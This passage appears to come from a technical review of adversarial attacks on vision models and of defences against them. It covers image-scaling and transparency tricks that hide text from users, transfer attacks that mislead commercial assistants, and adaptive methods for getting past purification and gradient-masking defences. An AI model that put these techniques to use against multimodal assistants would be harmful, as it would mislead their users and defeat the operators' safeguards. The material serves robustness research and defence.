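Yi and colleagues recommend blending each video frame with black, as most players do, before passing it to the detector. This works for people who use those players. But in their survey, YouTube's and Google Drive's players use grey and the iPhone's photo app uses white, so no single background matches what every viewer sees.

A more dependable approach is to flatten the file once, when it arrives, and use the result for both display and analysis. The choice of background then matters much less, because the person and the model get the same pixels. The image can be shrunk at the same point, so that any hidden text that appears in the shrunken version also appears on the user's screen.

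This helps only if somebody looks at the picture. Nobody does when a filter checks millions of uploads, so the operator needs an automatic test. Xia and Chen built one for attacks that use transparency. A hidden picture stays hidden only if its brightness values hardly overlap with those of the visible picture, so their detector blends each file with 256 shades of grey and checks for that separation. It flagged all 1,000 attack pictures and none of 1,000 ordinary ones. If a service has no use for transparency, rejecting files that contain it would be simpler.

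Neither remedy stops an assistant from obeying visible text in an image. Trail of Bits therefore considers it most important to require the user's explicit consent before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

### Rotations, shifts and warps

The remaining manipulations would pass the pixel-value check, because a person who sees exactly what the network received still recognises the original scene.

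Pixel budgets fail for manipulations such as small shifts. If a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge moves one pixel to the side, the pixels along the edge change by 255 steps. This is the largest possible change under L∞, though nobody would notice it.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched for the most damaging combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to about a tenth of the picture's width and height. They tried 775 combinations per picture and needed no gradients. This search lowered an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from about 76% to about 31%. A random combination did much less harm.

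People notice a 30-degree rotation but may attribute it to a carelessly held camera. The researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy by training the classifier on badly positioned images and taking a vote among its predictions for several randomly moved copies of each image.

A warp moves different parts of the picture by different small amounts. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), Chaowei Xiao, Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues used gradients to find a displacement for every pixel, with a penalty when neighbouring pixels moved differently. With full access to the models, they fooled two CIFAR-10 classifiers on more than 98% of pictures. People asked to choose the more realistic of an original and its warped version picked the warped one about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Resizing or slightly blurring the picture might disturb a finely tuned warp,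 but an attacker who expects this can account for those changes when searching for the warp.

### A few pixels, changed strongly

An attacker can also leave most of an image unchanged. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Su, Vargas and Sakurai changed a single pixel, using only the classifier's scores to choose its position and colour. They could get about 68% of CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels each, classified into at least one wrong class, compared with about 16% of the much larger ImageNet images.

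A recent attack confines its changes to two thin crossing lines. Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, changed 1,532 pixels of a 384 × 384 picture, or 1.04%. In their controlled tests, each value could change by up to 64/255. On 300 COCO pictures, with COCO's 80 categories as the possible labels, the accuracy of all four encoders fell sharply:

| Image encoder | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy after XSPA |
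|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.7% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.7% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 63.7% |

In a test on OpenCLIP, the attack produced the chosen label less often with the crossed lines (83.4% of cases) than with the same number of pixels that had the steepest gradients (94.4%).

These manipulations mostly disrupt vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5's caption score, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 78.6 to 46.4. Hu and colleagues also checked 214 pictures for the attacker's chosen object. CLIP picked it in 177 of them, but the captions of another model, BLIP-2, never mentioned it.

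The size of this change depends on the pixel measure. It covers about 1% of the picture by L0, but its L∞ size is eight times the common budget of 8/255. Its L2 size can reach about 4,300, not far below the 5,300 of a picture in which every value changes by 8 steps.

The paper's title calls the changes imperceptible, but its appendix contains neither this claim nor any results from human viewers. A line that differs from a clear sky by up to a quarter of the brightness range would probably be visible. A median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, can remove thin lines if the neighbourhood is large enough, but the study doesn't test one.

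### Colour and lighting

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018), Hosseini and Poovendran applied one hue shift and one saturation shift to all the pixels in an image, varying the shifts until the classifier's label changed. The VGG16 network classified only 5.7% of the resulting CIFAR-10 images correctly. A person would notice that a strawberry was blue but still recognise it by its shape. The change far exceeds any usual limit on pixel changes, and no filter can reliably restore the right colours, because real objects and lighting also vary in colour.

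Changes in lighting can look more natural. Hu and colleagues compared their attack with three that imitate light, using the same images and encoders. The first column gives results for clean images. "Relighting" is an attack that Liu, Ruan and colleagues published in 2025.

| Image encoder | Clean | Natural light | Shadow | Relighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 94% | 84% | 46% |
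| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 93% | 79% | 51% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 97% | 82% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 97% | 95% | 84% |

Simple light and shadow did little harm to most of these encoders, but relighting the scene did much more. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the relit pictures at about 2.1 out of 4, compared with 3.65 for clean pictures. Evening out brightness and contrast may help against a uniform change in lighting, but it can't remove a shadow with a misleading shape.

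Attackers can also interfere with the camera. Yi and colleagues list published attacks that aim a laser at the lens, disturb the sensor with electromagnetic signals or a changed supply voltage, or use ultrasound to disrupt the image stabiliser. Most require special equipment or a position close to the camera, and they often cause blur, jitter or glare that an operator could notice. A limit on pixel changes has little meaning for these attacks because there is no unaltered file to compare with. Software can't recover a scene that the sensor never recorded properly, so shielding or a second sensor is a more promising defence.

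### Pictures redrawn by a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) uses one in an attack called PSI. The attack partly covers the original picture with noise and uses the generator to restore it. Between steps, the attack shifts parts of the picture slightly towards a target scene, as measured by public CLIP encoders. Because the generator keeps making the result look more like a photograph, the target's features tend to blend into existing surfaces. In one example, a giraffe's markings appear faintly on a shoe.

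The table compares PSI with FOA, an earlier attack that adds noise of up to 16/255. An attack succeeds if the judged similarity is at least 0.3, the same threshold used to test M-Attack. The "no warning" columns exclude answers that mention signs of tampering, such as noise or an overlay. The assistants date from 2024 and 2025.

| Assistant | FOA | FOA, no warning | PSI | PSI, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
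| GPT-5 | 75.8% | 56.5% | 78.6% | 62.8% |
| Grok-4 | 80.0% | 72.7% | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.5% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.6% | 10.4% | 21.8% | 15.2% |

PSI's success rate is only slightly higher than that of older attacks, except on Claude, and the diffusion model accounts for little of the difference. A version that changed pixels directly, with a budget of 16/255, succeeded on GPT-5 in 75.5% of cases. Without the gradual matching of picture regions to the target, success fell to 22.8%. The diffusion model mainly makes the pictures cleaner. The comparison with older attacks also calls for caution, because M-Attack reached only 73.8% on GPT-5 in this comparison but 93% to 98% in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

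PSI limits each adjustment but not the total change, so a pixel budget doesn't measure it. Yao and colleagues judged visibility with automatic scores and didn't test it with human viewers. They acknowledge that the added shapes become noticeable on smooth or nearly empty images.

Assistants can often detect the manipulation when asked directly. GPT-5 flagged 82% of PSI's pictures as manipulated, and Gemini and Grok each flagged 85%, without flagging any clean ones. Claude 3.5 flagged none, although it was the hardest to fool. A separate check is therefore a simple safeguard for some assistants, but it misses roughly one manipulated picture in six.

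Ordinary image processing helps less. These are the success rates on GPT-5 after each treatment:

| Treatment | FOA | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Blurring | 58.7% | 61.1% |
| JPEG compression | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 19.7% | 34.2% |

Blurring and compression weaken both attacks about equally, which gives little support to the claim that PSI's changes survive processing better. PSI's changes survive better only under purification, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. This may be because they have already passed through such a model once.

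## Which defences hold

A defence has to work against an attacker who knows how it works, and few defences do. The main exception is adversarial training, but even the best models trained this way misclassify many perturbed images. Cleaning an image before it reaches the model stops many published attacks, though mainly those whose designers didn't plan for it. Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical proof, but only for very small changes to the image.

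### Training on perturbed images

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training searches for weights that give a low average loss on the worst allowed version of each picture. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, express the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

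minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem. Nobody can solve it exactly for a large network, so training uses a short PGD run instead:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their labels.
2. Perturb each picture with a few steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures and adjust the weights to lower it.
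4. Go on to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

The earlier example illustrates this effect. It separates cats from dogs using two measurements, one large but noisy and the other tiny but consistent, and the attacker can shift either by 0.02.

| Measurement the classifier uses | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Large but noisy | 84% | 84% |
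| Tiny but consistent | 98% | 2% |

Ordinary training leads the classifier to rely on the tiny measurement, and adversarial training shifts it to the large one. The classifier loses 14 points of clean accuracy because it stops using evidence that is real but easy to fake. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues made a similar argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019).

### The cost in computation and clean accuracy

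Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass, the same computation as an ordinary training step. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) used five PGD steps per weight update, so each update took about six times the usual computation. The researchers trained on ImageNet for only ten epochs to save time.

Training with a single attack step only doubles the computation, but it can fail badly because the network may learn to resist that one step while remaining vulnerable to longer attacks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that XCiT-L12, the largest of its three transformers, reached 43.78% robust accuracy when trained with one attack step and 47.60% with two.

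Researchers are still trying to make single-step training reliable. *SORA* (2026) reports 57.26% clean accuracy and 18.56% under AutoAttack for a small ResNet on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The budget was 8/255, so these figures aren't comparable with the 4/255 scores below.

Papers rarely report what the same network achieves with ordinary training, so the loss of clean accuracy is harder to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made that comparison for the defended models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for such classifiers. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture, with differences ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better.

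The true loss of clean accuracy may be larger, because Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes for standard architectures, and newer recipes do better. Liu and colleagues trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 21 points.

### The best scores on ImageNet

A Swin-L transformer with an added component called MeanSparse has the highest robust accuracy of the 30 models in Bunzel's comparison. It classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly, but only 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

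That score may be slightly too high. MeanSparse replaces features close to their average value with the average itself, which flattens the loss in places and can mislead a gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse model at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, the score falls from 44.78% to 42.25%. A drop of that size would leave the ImageNet model at about 60%, roughly the same as the Swin-L without MeanSparse.

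The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, and its top score is not the highest published. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which puts its best model at about 71%. That model is a vision transformer with about a billion weights, trained on DataComp-1B, a set of about a billion captioned images from the web.

The leaderboard's top entries are also less varied than their number suggests. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 were Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L, smaller versions of these, or models built on them.

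### What raises the score

Architecture makes a large difference to robustness even when the number of weights stays about the same. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compared ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 36.7% for ResNet-50 and 46.2% for ConvNeXt-T, which also had slightly higher clean accuracy.

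Much of the gain came from a few design changes that work better together than alone. In a shorter training run, the smooth activation function GELU alone added 1.5 points to ResNet-50's robust accuracy, while cutting the image into separate tiles in the first layer alone lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Together, the two changes added 5.3 points. Adding wider layers that filter each channel separately raised the gain to 6.9 points.

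The training recipe can matter as much as the design. The ten-epoch training in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* gave the transformer Swin-B 38.61% robust accuracy. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* cites 47.42% for another team's Swin-B, with almost the same clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Croce and Hein | 68.9% | 36.7% |
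| ConvNeXt-T, Croce and Hein | 70.7% | 46.2% |
| Swin-B, ten epochs | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| Swin-B, another team's recipe | 75.1% | 47.4% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The two top rows come from 1,000 pictures and two of AutoAttack's four attacks, so they may be slightly generous compared with the others.

Larger networks are also more robust. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein trained several sizes of ConvNeXt in the same way, and robust accuracy rose from about 49% for the smallest to about 56% for the base size.

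The effect of extra data is clearest on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic pictures to the training set. Their best model reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.8% robust accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' network in 2017. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 models that Bunzel compared used no extra data, so the billion-picture experiment is the main evidence that data helps there too. That experiment also used a much larger model, so the effects of data and model size are hard to separate.

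More data and larger models won't bring robust accuracy to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that it would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10, and their human viewers also labelled only about 90% of the perturbed images correctly. Against a very robust model, an attack at 8/255 sometimes changes a tiny image so much that the original label no longer fits.

### Resistance to other kinds of change

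Adversarial training prepares a model for the kind of change used in training. Croce and Hein took models trained at 4/255 and tested them on changes with other limits. L1 is the sum of the sizes of all changes to pixel values, with each value measured from 0 to 1. In the last two columns, the attack can make any change to 100 pixels or to one square of 16 × 16 pixels.

| Model | L∞ 4/255 | L2 of 2 | L1 of 75 | 100 pixels | Adversarial patch |
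|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 16.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2% | 30.6% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| XCiT-S | 41.7% | 45.3% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 18.7% |

ConvNeXt-T is the best of the three at the limit used in training, but XCiT-S, a transformer, resists L1 and L2 changes much better. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. ResNet kept 45.4% accuracy under AutoAttack's L∞ changes and 15.9% under an L1 attack, while PVTv2, a transformer, kept 38.2% and 46.1%. A leaderboard that tests only one L∞ limit can therefore rank models in the wrong order for attacks that use other kinds of change.

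Adversarial training gives some resistance that carries over to the adversarial patch. The patch reduced an ordinary DeiT-S, a vision transformer, to 0% accuracy, but an adversarially trained DeiT-S still reached 21.4%.

### Hardened detectors

A detector predicts both classes and box positions, so adversarial training has to deal with errors in both. A perturbation that damages the classes may do little to the boxes, and vice versa. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang computed two perturbations for each training picture, one to raise the classification loss and one to raise the position loss. They then trained the detector on whichever raised the total loss more.

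The detector was SSD, a one-stage model from the same period as early YOLO versions, and the attack budget was 8/255. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, its mAP under attack rose from less than 2 to about 30, which still leaves many objects undetected, and its mAP on clean pictures fell sharply, from about 72 to 48.

Later work focused on the backbone. A detector normally starts from a backbone trained on ImageNet without adversarial training, and this backbone already relies on fragile features. Detection datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so a short period of adversarial training on them may not replace those features. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), Xiao Li, Hang Chen and Xiaolin Hu instead started from a backbone adversarially trained as a classifier, attached an ordinary detector to it, and continued adversarial training on the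 whole model.

This made detectors considerably more robust than earlier methods had, without changing their structure, so detectors can benefit directly from progress on robust classifiers. Li, Chen and Hu also tested the earlier hardened detectors with stronger attacks and concluded that those defences had given a false sense of security.

Much of this work uses older detectors, and there seems to be little evidence on hardened versions of current YOLO models. Nguyen and colleagues name defences for small objects as another gap, which matters because their transfer attacks damaged the detection of small objects most.

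### Robust encoders for vision-language models

A developer can protect a vision-language model by hardening its image encoder without changing the language model. Two methods for CLIP encoders established this approach.

TeCoA, from Chengzhi Mao and colleagues' *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), fine-tunes the encoder on perturbed ImageNet images, pulling each image's embedding towards the text embedding of its correct class name. This makes the encoder a more robust classifier, but it also changes the embeddings of clean images, so a language model trained on the original embeddings gets unfamiliar input.

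FARE, which Christian Schlarmann, Naman Deep Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels and aims to keep the embeddings where they were:

minimise over f: average over x of [ max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Here f₀ is the original encoder and f is the new one, which must give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that f₀ gave the clean image. A developer can then replace LLaVA's encoder with f without retraining anything else.

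The table gives Schlarmann and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights, under attacks optimised against the whole model. The caption score is CIDEr on COCO, and the question score is accuracy on VQAv2.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
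| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE keeps clean performance better than TeCoA and usually matches or beats it under attack. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lowers LLaVA's clean caption score by 11%. Under attack at 4/255, its captions score only about 35% as high as the original model's clean captions.

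A poor caption is still much better than one the attacker wrote. Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output chosen sentences, using perturbation budgets of up to 4/255, and report that such attacks are no longer possible with the robust encoder.

*Double Visual Defense* (Zeyu Wang, Cihang Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a CLIP model from scratch on perturbed web pictures instead of briefly fine-tuning a finished one. The researchers also perturbed the pictures while teaching the complete vision-language model to follow instructions. Under attack, they report improvements over earlier robust models of about 20% in ImageNet classification, 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering. The new models also recognised clean pictures better than the earlier robust ones, so part of the accuracy loss in the table probably comes from the short fine-tuning.

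The strongest transfer attacks on GPT, Claude and Gemini use perturbations of 8/255 or 16/255, two to four times the 4/255 that these encoders are usually trained against. Adversarial training at 16/255 would probably reduce clean accuracy much more than training at 4/255 does. The companies don't disclose their encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these assistants already uses such training.

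### Cleaning the picture first

A service can process each uploaded image to remove the perturbation, without changing the model. JPEG compression requires the least computation. It divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of waves and rounds the strength of each wave, with the coarsest rounding for the waves that carry fine detail.

Diffusion purification adds noise and then removes it with an image generator. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture, which the generator has to fill in.

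Zhao and colleagues tested both methods against M-Attack-V2, their transfer attack on commercial assistants, at 16/255. The t values measure how much noise the purification adds.

| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Diffusion purification, t = 25 | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Diffusion purification, t = 75 | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4o, 67% on Claude and 97% on Gemini. JPEG compression barely changes the rates on GPT-4o and Claude, and lowers the rate on Gemini somewhat. JPEG mainly discards fine detail, and a pattern that survives the attack's random crops and enlargements probably doesn't depend on that detail.

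Strong purification removes nearly all of the effect. The remaining 6 to 8% is close to the judge's false-positive rate, since older attacks that barely transfer, such as SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, score 3 to 7% after the same purification.

By a rough calculation that assumes t counts steps on the usual schedule of 1,000, purification adds noise with a standard deviation of about 12 pixel levels out of 255 at t = 25 and about 33 at the stronger setting, t = 75. The adversarial perturbation is at most 16 levels. At t = 75 the noise also hides small print, distant faces and fine texture, which the generator then has to fill in without the original detail. Zhao and colleagues say that purification at this level approaches regenerating the image. They report no scores for clean pictures after purification, so it is unknown how much it would worsen results for ordinary users.

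The attack also wasn't designed to get through the purification. An attacker could try this without the assistant's weights, because diffusion models are public. The attacker can purify the picture at each step of the search, just as M-Attack-V2 already crops it at each step, and average over several draws of the noise.

Such adaptation has worked on classifiers. DiffPure, the purification method in these tests, had about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in its original evaluation. Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim measured about 47% with a better-adapted attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). The defence still offers some protection, but much less than the original test suggested.

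### How defences fall to adapted attacks

Many defences make the gradient useless without removing the harmful perturbations. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a value from 100 to 101 then changes nothing, because both become 96. The gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But 105 becomes 112, so an attacker can still change what the model receives by raising the value further.

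In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. The developers of each claimed that it resisted white-box attacks, but offered no formal proof. Seven relied on gradients that misled the attacker. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

BPDA lets an attacker approximate gradients through steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Rounding changes a value only slightly, so the attacker can treat its slope as 1. If a defence includes random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

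One of the broken defences cleaned pictures with methods that included JPEG compression and random cropping. The adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The same mistake still occurs. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a classifier that combines noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions with predictions from several of its layers. The classifier scored well under AutoAttack. Perturbations computed against it looked like the target class to people, which seemed to show that it relied on the same features as people.

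Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić and colleagues re-examined the defence a few months later in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They found that its random noise and its method of combining predictions hid the gradients an attacker needs. Using standard adaptive techniques, they cut its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 to below 15% on both. A good AutoAttack score and natural-looking perturbations had not been enough to show that the defence worked.

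RobustBench generally excludes models from its leaderboard if they have zero gradients, random steps or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. It also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which can lower a listed model's score. Diffusion purification breaks the rule against random steps, so its results need a separate adaptive test.

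Adversarial training has held up better under this kind of testing because it adds nothing that hides the gradient. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks did not overturn Mądry and colleagues' results.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing guarantees robustness to every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and outputs the class the classifier chooses most often.

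Let pA be the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an L2 length below R can then change the answer:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.64.

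The proof works because a perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by its own length. If that length is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most votes can't change. In the worst case, a perturbation of length d lowers the leading class's probability to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

At d = 0.64 this gives Φ(1.28 − 1.28), or 50%. The runner-up can rise to 50% at most, which is a tie.

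The weakness is that the guaranteed radius R, 0.64, is small. Changing all 150,528 values of a picture by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 12.2, which is 19 times R. Spread evenly over the picture, a length of 0.64 allows each value to change by only about 0.4/255, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 has a length of 1, so it also falls outside the guarantee.

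Adding more noise increases the guaranteed radius but soon destroys the picture. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can guarantee a radius of only about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A radius of 12.2 would need σ of about 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised that to 71% at the same small radius by passing each noisy copy through a diffusion model before classifying it. Each certificate takes many thousands of runs of the classifier, which is far too slow for live video. A smoothed model may resist larger changes in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

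Detectors need a different version of randomized smoothing because they output positions as well as classes. In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed running the detector on many noisy copies of an image and taking the median of each box coordinate. A few extreme predictions hardly affect a median, though they can shift an average a long way.

For a perturbation of length d, the new median must lie between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) percentiles of the old values. If d is half of σ, those are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a pedestrian's box has a median of 100 pixels, with 97 at the 31st percentile and 104 at the 69th. The attacker can then move the edge only within the range from 97 to 104, and the box still covers the pedestrian. If the noise makes the detector's boxes vary widely, the two percentiles lie far apart and the guarantee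 is too loose to be useful.
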